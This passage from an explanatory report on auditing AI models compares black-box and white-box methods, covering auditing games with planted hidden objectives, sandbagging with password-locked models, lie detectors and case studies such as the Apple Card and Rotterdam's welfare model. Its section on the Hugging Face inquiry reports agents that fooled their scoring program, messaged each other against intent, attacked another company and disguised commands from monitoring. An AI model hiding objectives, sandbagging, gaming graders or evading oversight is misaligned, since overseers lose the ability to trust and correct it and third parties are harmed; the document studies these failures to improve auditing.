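The best defence of white-box findings is that an examiner can choose the method and then try to disprove the result. An applicant whose bank writes that her income counted against her cannot test that claim on the model. An examiner who believes that a feature causes a behaviour can predict what changing the feature will do, then change it and check. The obvious prediction about the "unsafe and risky code" feature failed, and the researchers had to revise their account of it. An examiner can also steer the model along unrelated directions to see how much of an effect would have appeared anyway.

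This deals with only part of Bordt and colleagues' objection that a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation. Suppose a loan model refuses anyone for whom either of two internal signals is on, one for low income and one for missed payments, and both are on for the applicant. If the examiner switches off either signal alone, the model still refuses, but if she switches off both, it approves the loan. Another examiner could repeat these experiments and get the same results, but the results would not identify one signal as *the* reason for the refusal.

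That is good enough for many of an examiner's purposes. To find out whether a chatbot's answers depend on users' politics, or whether a model misbehaves more when signs of a test are suppressed, she needs a reliable answer but not a unique explanation of the model. The lack of a single reason is still a problem for the applicant who asks why the bank refused her.

The defence also depends on the examiner being independent. In the system cards, the company that built the model chose the directions, steering strength and scenarios, and decided what to publish. Controls and unflattering results make the cards more credible than a letter from a bank, but the cards are still a provider's account of its own product. An outside examiner would need to be able to run the same kinds of experiments with her own directions and scenarios.

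## Do auditors with more access find more?

An auditor who can experiment on a model's internals has more ways to look for faults than one who can only query it. To test whether auditors with more access find more, researchers plant a fault in a model, give auditors different tools or levels of access, and count who finds it. The results depend heavily on the fault. Access to internals barely improved estimates of a fairness gap, but without it, simulated auditors could not tell that a provider was falsifying its answers. With language models that hide a behaviour, black-box tools have sometimes done better than white-box ones.

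### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described an "auditing game", in which auditors investigate a model with a fault that only the organisers know about. The organisers had trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training instead of what the score is supposed to measure.

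*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through a programming interface.

This result favours deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill.

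The game also combined white-box with outside-the-box access. A provider could let an examiner search the training data without giving her the weights, or the reverse, so a regulator would want to know which kind of access mattered. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. An agent working alone won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, so the human teams probably benefited from both. This inference is tentative, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, and they sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not.

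Auditors can find problems by reviewing training data, even without access to the weights. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box tests missed a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditors knew whom it served, while a review of the training data flagged planted examples.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Because a game with one model cannot show which tools work in general, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some invent citations about AI safety, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

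Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers instilled it either with example conversations that showed the behaviour or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, with either a milder method that gave it evasive answers to imitate or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it listed ten suspected behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, so every success rate in this table comes from 896 audits, except in the fifth row, which covers three configurations.

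| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
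| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. The auditor can have it continue plain text outside any conversation, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose first words the auditor has chosen. These techniques may bring out things that the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant.

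None of the three techniques beat ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own inputs. They succeeded only when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. Access was the same in both cases, so the gain of roughly 17 to 23 percentage points came entirely from using it better. Sheshadri and colleagues class these techniques as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow any of them, so a regulator who wants to use them has to ask for more access than a customer's account provides.

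Five of the tools were white-box: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two methods that turn activations into words. Their average effect on the success rate depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

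These four figures average very close to zero. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate by 13 points, partly because it made models admit to faults they did not have. The other four white-box tools raised the success rate by about 3 points on average.

The black-box tools' advantage also shrank on the hardest targets. Plain-text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had received the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. Nobody knows which of the four versions a real model with a concealed fault would resemble, so the tools may rank differently on such a model.

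White-box tools still helped find particular behaviours. In one model, ordinary chat revealed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 because it showed the agent features related to AI governance, which led it to ask about AI policy. Written descriptions of the activations raised it to 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Making those models write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

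### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and gave the output to a language model, which tried to name the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not make the agent more successful, a discrepancy they call the "tool-to-agent gap".

One cause is that the agent made little use of the tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, agents often used a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

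Other tools distracted the agent. With summaries from Petri, it detected a model giving in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but detected an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. When the agent read the summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and in half of these audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

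The agent could also misread the right evidence. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

An auditor with white-box access can still send every query that a black-box auditor can, so the extra access cannot reduce what she is able to find. If she does worse with a white-box tool, the tool has misled her or used up her time. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about how current tools work when a fairly weak agent uses them than about the value of access. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's setup may matter less as agents become more capable.

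The scoring also doesn't count false alarms. An agent that lists ten suspicions wins if one is right, but a regulator given that list would still have to find out which one.

### Where queries are nearly enough

Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of deeper access against that of more queries or more computing power. In their simulations, the auditor is a neural network that learns to detect a fault from examples with known answers. They write P(ℓ, n, p) for the best performance it reaches with access level ℓ, n queries and p adjustable parameters, and draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, an auditor can substitute queries for access, or access for queries.

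The first access level provides only the model's final output. The second adds the score or probabilities behind that output, and further levels add hidden-layer activations, starting with the layer nearest the output. No level includes weights, gradients or training data, so none gives full white-box access.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different fairness gaps, where a fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. An auditing network then estimated each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the network was large enough to use them. The small benefit from deeper access is plausible because a fairness gap is by definition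 a difference between outputs. An examiner comparing a bank's approval rates for men and women should therefore ask for more test cases before asking for the model's weights.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) also found queries very effective, this time with models trained on data from real patients. Liu and Yang built eight models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 inputs, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models. It audited each copy three times and found 23 of the 24 flaws every time. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

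These flaws were large. If the original model gave a patient in an affected subgroup a 50% risk, the flawed copy gave 27%. Liu and Yang had also told the auditor which three kinds of problem to report, and their own script for detecting those kinds found all 24 flaws. Their results therefore show that queries can reveal large flaws of a known kind. Queries would be much less likely to reveal a flaw with a rare trigger, such as a secret code in a loan application.

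Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of two unflawed neural networks and asked for a formula that reproduced the networks' predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% when the auditor could only query the networks. Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights would help the auditor find flaws.

The auditor also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but very small, and the program could not find 15% of the 1,089 at all. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models. An examiner with query access can test each report with further queries, but must allow time for it.

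### When the provider may falsify its answers

A dishonest provider could secretly swap the model, as Yadav and colleagues warned, or the input, as Goyal and colleagues simulated. To swap the input when an examiner submits an application that its model would refuse, a bank could find a similar application that the model approves by about the same margin and report that result instead.

The auditor had to distinguish honest answers from substituted ones. Goyal and colleagues measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the model's predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of its network.

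Access to the score behind each prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the application the model processed, which the auditor can compare with the one she sent.

In this experiment, no number of queries could make up for a lack of access. But even with the gains from access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the auditor would still miss many substitutions. The experiment also assumes that the bank hands over the real activations for the substituted application. A bank that invented activations to match the examiner's application would be harder to catch. If the examiner ran the model on her own computer, she would not need to trust the bank's answers, but she would still have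 to check that the bank used the same model for its customers.

### Detecting lies

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could recognise when a language model was lying. They used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the examples the auditor learned from, the model received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

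Seeing one hidden layer raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data only partly made up for not seeing a layer. With 3,000 example conversations but no hidden layer, the auditor reached 0.90, compared with 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it reached 0.98. A provider might therefore be able to give an examiner most of the benefit of full access by revealing a single layer, but the size of that benefit varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

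The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer when a user had stated a harmful intent. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, the detectors performed no better than chance on lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. Training on more examples of the original lies usually made the results on new kinds slightly worse. The detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. If a provider reports that its lie detector scores 0.99, an examiner should ask which kinds of lie it was not trained on.

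### Models that underperform on purpose

Tests for dangerous abilities are misleading if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models scored below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

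The game compared auditing with and without further training, not black-box with white-box access, since the auditors had the weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. For the next 80 person-hours, they could also train the models.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers.

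In the first phase, the auditors relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. They concluded that only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was sandbagging on many of the tests. The first team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. The auditors were also 95% confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of the small, honest model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

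A deception probe gave raised readings on Cedar in many tests, but the auditors did not trust it enough to act on them. They had some reason for caution, because the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the first team had trained one honest model and one sandbagging model to overuse.

Training was more effective. The auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a test, and its scores rose so much that they became 96% confident it was sandbagging. They also became less suspicious of one of the honest models. But they lowered their confidence that Oak was sandbagging to 49%, though they had rightly suspected it in the first phase. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time to try training it on those. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

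Such training can also improve honest models. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so a jump in the score does not prove that a model was holding back. The method is better at revealing what a model can do than at showing whether it was hiding an ability. An examiner who wants to know how dangerous the model is may need to know only what it can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

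### Why the comparisons disagree

The hidden-objective game and AuditBench tested different auditors with different material, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The successful teams in the game were people with access to the training data. AuditBench's agent couldn't see the training data and had to finish within 25,000 tokens (words and word fragments). It could have done badly with white-box tools that would have helped a skilled person with more time.

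Auditors' success also depends on their opponents. The sandbagging team designed its models to defeat particular auditing methods. In an easier practice game, where the team made only a token effort, auditors with only black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models and did not wrongly accuse any honest ones. Deeper access does not guarantee success against a determined opponent. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) caused both black-box and white-box audits to produce confident wrong answers.

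Planted faults make these comparisons possible because the researchers know the right answer, but they may be unlike the faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault can change a small, recognisable part of a model's internals, which may make white-box tools look better than they would on a natural fault. Planted faults could also make the tools look worse, since a fault that a developer trains a model to hide may be harder to find than one that arises by accident.

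*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours nobody had planted. The researchers searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding error, then edited the prompt to see what changed it. In one case, misleading parameter names had caused a model's error. An AI agent read each transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here.

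The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. An examiner could usually see both in the transcript anyway. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may be more useful for complicated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript. Without that comparison, an examiner usually cannot tell how much the white-box evidence added.

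## What do documents, data, code and interviews add?

People at the bank chose the loan model's training data, tested the model, argued about the results and set the cut-off at 60. The model's weights contain hardly any trace of this, so an examiner needs outside-the-box access to the bank's records and staff to learn about it. In the auditing games, access to training data helped auditors find faults that researchers had planted. Examiners have also used records to find faults in real products, but they have had to work with missing files, falsified logs and limits on what they could ask.

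### What different records can reveal

Training data show which people a model learned from. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so a loan model usually learns little about the kinds of people the bank used to turn away. If the bank rarely lent to self-employed applicants, their scores may depend on a handful of cases, and an auditor can't tell that from the scores alone.

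Code and design documents show what the developers chose and any reasons they recorded. The bank's formula subtracts 6 points for each missed payment. Its analysts might have estimated that figure from past losses or copied it from an older scorecard, and the formula works the same either way.

Internal test results and complaint logs can show that the bank knew about a fault before launch and left it unfixed, such as a fraud filter that often blocked people who had recently changed their name.

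Interviews are most useful for finding out how people use the product. The bank's policy may require a loan officer to review every refusal, but the officers may say they have a minute for each case and nearly always confirm the score. The examiner can check their account against the logs. If officers overturned 3 of 20,000 refusals, the review is probably a formality.

Casper and colleagues identify three uses for such material. The first is designing better tests. An examiner who wants to train a model further can save time by using the developers' code and settings, which may have taken weeks or months to refine. If she knows which tests the developers ran, she can run different ones.

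Records can also help an auditor decide where to look for problems. For example, if the people who rated a chatbot's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, she can check whether the chatbot has picked up that group's biases.

The third use is tracing a fault to its source. Researchers searching widely used training datasets have found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Design documents may show whether the developers knew about such material and what they did about it.

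### A system-level audit, from scope to follow-up

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out one of the first complete procedures for auditing an AI product together with the organisation that builds it. The procedure is meant for companies that audit their own products before release. Its five stages would apply to the bank as follows.

1. **Scoping.** The auditor establishes what the loan product is for, whom it could harm and which standards it must meet. She decides whether the audit covers the fraud filter and the loan officers as well as the model. She hardly touches the product at this stage.
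2. **Mapping.** She finds out who built and approved each part, and interviews them. She also starts a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways the product could fail that engineers use to decide which dangers to deal with first.
3. **Collecting documents.** She checks the bank's files against a list of what should exist. This includes a datasheet, which describes how the bank gathered its data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, she may tell the team to write it or write it herself.
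4. **Testing.** She tests the failures that rank highest on her list, partly with applications designed to cause them, and rates each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** She compares the results with the standards from the first stage and agrees with the developers on a plan for fixing the problems. She then writes a report, supported by a file from which someone else could reconstruct the main decisions.

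Testing comes fourth so that auditors can use the interviews and documents to decide what to test. An auditor who started with the model might spend weeks measuring its error rates before learning that loan officers never see its warnings.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two hypothetical products. Auditing a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile might lead the company to retrain the model on more varied faces and ask users for consent. Auditing a tool that screens families for child abuse might lead the company to stall or cancel the project.

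The follow-up is the least settled part of the audit. If the auditor finds that the product makes more errors for one group, the developers will want to know how close to equal the error rates must be. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but don't propose any.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adapt this kind of procedure for assessors from outside the team. They provide interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the product affects, and a rubric for rating each stage of development. They tried the procedure on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the procedure can find problems specific to each system.

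### How much confidence an audit can provide

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Each level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it should detect | What it can still miss |
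|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Grey-box access, records of decisions and incidents, part of the training data, interviews across departments | Negligence, and test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in anything the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
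| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, and any process or member of staff relevant to the audit | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

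In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for companies of this kind and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimated, with what they called great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

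Below AAL-3, an auditor has to assume that the company isn't seriously trying to deceive her, and at AAL-1 she largely takes its statements at face value. Today's audits are therefore better at finding carelessness than fraud.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions, and New York's financial regulator investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women.

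According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators read several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing similar people, on data about nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, and men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

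The bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. These factors were lawful, but the explanations alone could not have cleared the bank of discrimination. A lender could give every woman it refused a true and lawful reason while approving men with the same weakness. An examiner has to compare many applicants to detect this.

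The investigation also found failings unrelated to how a model computes a credit limit. The bank was under pressure to launch the card by a particular date and seemed unprepared for customers to be surprised by their limits. It made them wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped within days of the public complaints. The Department thought more openness with customers could have reduced the confusion, so its findings also support giving people explanations.

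The regression compares people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it does not show whether those characteristics reflect earlier discrimination. The Department acknowledges that credit scores can perpetuate such discrimination. The published report also omits the details of the regression, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose an average of about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for fraud investigations. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a reconstruction of the model from its code, the trained model file and the data behind it.

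Getting these materials took nearly two years. The journalists sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a model. The city refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, but it accidentally left real records, without names, in the code of some charts it sent. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public had to wait until six years after the model was introduced to get a full picture of how it worked.

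The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. Age had nearly three times as much influence on the score as the next most influential input, and younger people received higher risk scores. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

About half the people in the training data had a fraud label. If that was also true of the 52 young people, the 95% margin of error on their fraud rate would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/52), or roughly 14 percentage points. With 880 people it would be about 3 points. The model also had to learn how age interacts with hundreds of other inputs, and 52 people are far too few for that.

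A recipient might have received the explanation "your age raised your score". Even if it had matched the model's computation perfectly, she would not have learned how little evidence the model had about people her age, or that the fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

The records also helped the journalists design tests. They took the real people in the training data, set everyone's sex to male and then to female, and compared the scores. People were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold when listed as female as when listed as male. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch. Such tests need only query access, but the records gave the journalists realistic cases and a list of inputs worth changing.

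Internal documents showed that Rotterdam knew its model was weak. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. When the city chose people at random, it found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means that the model found 50% more breaches among the same number of people, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking none.

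The code for Rotterdam's model contained a script for checking whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used it. An auditor who read only the code might have credited Rotterdam with using the script to test for bias. The city also said that similar internal assessments later found bias it couldn't remove, and that it suspended the model in 2021 for this reason.

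Lighthouse Reports' tests show that the model treated otherwise identical people differently, which is strong evidence about how it worked. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the data it obtained did not show who had committed fraud. The tests also apply only to the version in use in 2020 and 2021.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

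Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare-fraud model, and Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the attempt in 2025. The city took far more care than many other public bodies. France's social security agency, for example, confirmed to the journalists that it had never audited its own model for bias.

Amsterdam chose a type of model that people could read and tested it before using it. When the tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants too often, the developers reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and the city abandoned the project.

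With a readable model, a caseworker could have accurately told each person what had raised their score. None of those explanations would have shown that the errors had shifted from one group to another. The city had to compare results across groups during the pilot to see that shift, and an auditor would also need to know about the earlier correction to understand it.

### An inquiry into agents that attacked another company

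In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the only outside inquiry and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

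Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with the company on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

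The researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of these redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used.

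The inquiry therefore relied on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. It found that many agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program operated. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway. An explanation of one agent's actions would not have shown how hundreds of agents divided up the work.

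OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other examiners could use the same method to check whether a company has given them most of its records.

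The transcripts were also hard to read because many were millions of words and symbols long. The researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

The inquiry explained much of what the agents did, but it did not cover whether OpenAI had taken due care. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, notes in a summary with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. Public information on these matters comes largely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it missed or failed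 to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

These admissions are credible because they damage the company, but METR did not check OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also describes the main model as an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit limited to the company's public products would have missed that model, which supports Brundage and colleagues' argument that auditors should examine the whole company.

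### Missing and falsified records

An examiner can read only the records that someone has kept. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, companies rarely save some of the most direct evidence of what a model did, such as its activations and the full text it was working from, and this evidence disappears quickly. Suppliers may also update a model without telling anyone. If the loan applicant complains after six months, the bank may no longer be able to run the model that refused her.

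People also write differently when they expect an auditor to read their writing. A bank's staff might fill their minutes with reassuring statements and discuss their doubts by phone. Similarly, the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts, so they developed a way to display one command while running another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

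Examiners can make such deception harder by comparing records that different people or systems produced. Minutes that describe careful human review are less convincing if computer logs show that each review took ten seconds. Brundage and colleagues also recommend sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting employees who report problems. They think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds records without good reason.

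Even complete and honest records may not reveal a fault. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

A careful process does not prove that a product works well. Kim and colleagues say that their framework does not establish that good processes cause good outcomes, so they use it to assess both. Amsterdam tested and corrected its model and still got a biased result. Another city might skip every check and get a good result by luck. Examiners therefore still have to test the product, even when its records are perfect.

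### The charge of audit washing

A company can commission a narrow audit and advertise it as proof that its product is safe, which critics call "audit washing". The danger is greatest when the company chooses the auditor, limits the questions and controls what the auditor may publish. Raji and colleagues warned in 2020 that internal audits could become "acts of reputation management", and Kim and colleagues observe that audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable.

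The Hugging Face inquiry shows that an auditor can come under pressure even when it isn't paid. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California law, so the researchers depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redaction.

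Defenders of such audits can reply that a limited audit is still better than a company's self-assessment, provided that the limits are public. Readers of METR's report can see that it does not evaluate OpenAI's safeguards. Citing the report as evidence that those safeguards work would be audit washing, but METR does not do so. The assurance levels similarly show readers how much the auditor had to take on trust.

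Brundage and colleagues also want to reduce companies' influence over their auditors. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that companies not be able to shop around for a favourable auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

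These safeguards would help, but the strictest would come last. Independence requirements are lightest at AAL-1, the level that was already achievable in January 2026. Starting at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. The charge of audit washing is weakest against the Apple Card and Rotterdam investigations, because neither Goldman Sachs nor the city chose the investigators or set their questions. But Rotterdam could decide which records to hand over, and the journalists got the training data only because the city made a mistake.

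## How do medical and financial regulators assess opaque models?

Medical and financial regulators dealt with models that nobody could fully explain long before language models became common. In the United States, both rely mainly on evidence of how well a model performs, and neither generally requires SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. The maker of a medical device usually has to satisfy the regulator with this evidence before selling the device, while a bank tests its own models and supervisors review the work later.

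### Why explanations may mislead doctors

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not require medical AI to be explainable. Like Rudin, they object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. A doctor who reads one may come away with what they call "ersatz understanding", believing she understands a prediction when she has only read a plausible account of it.

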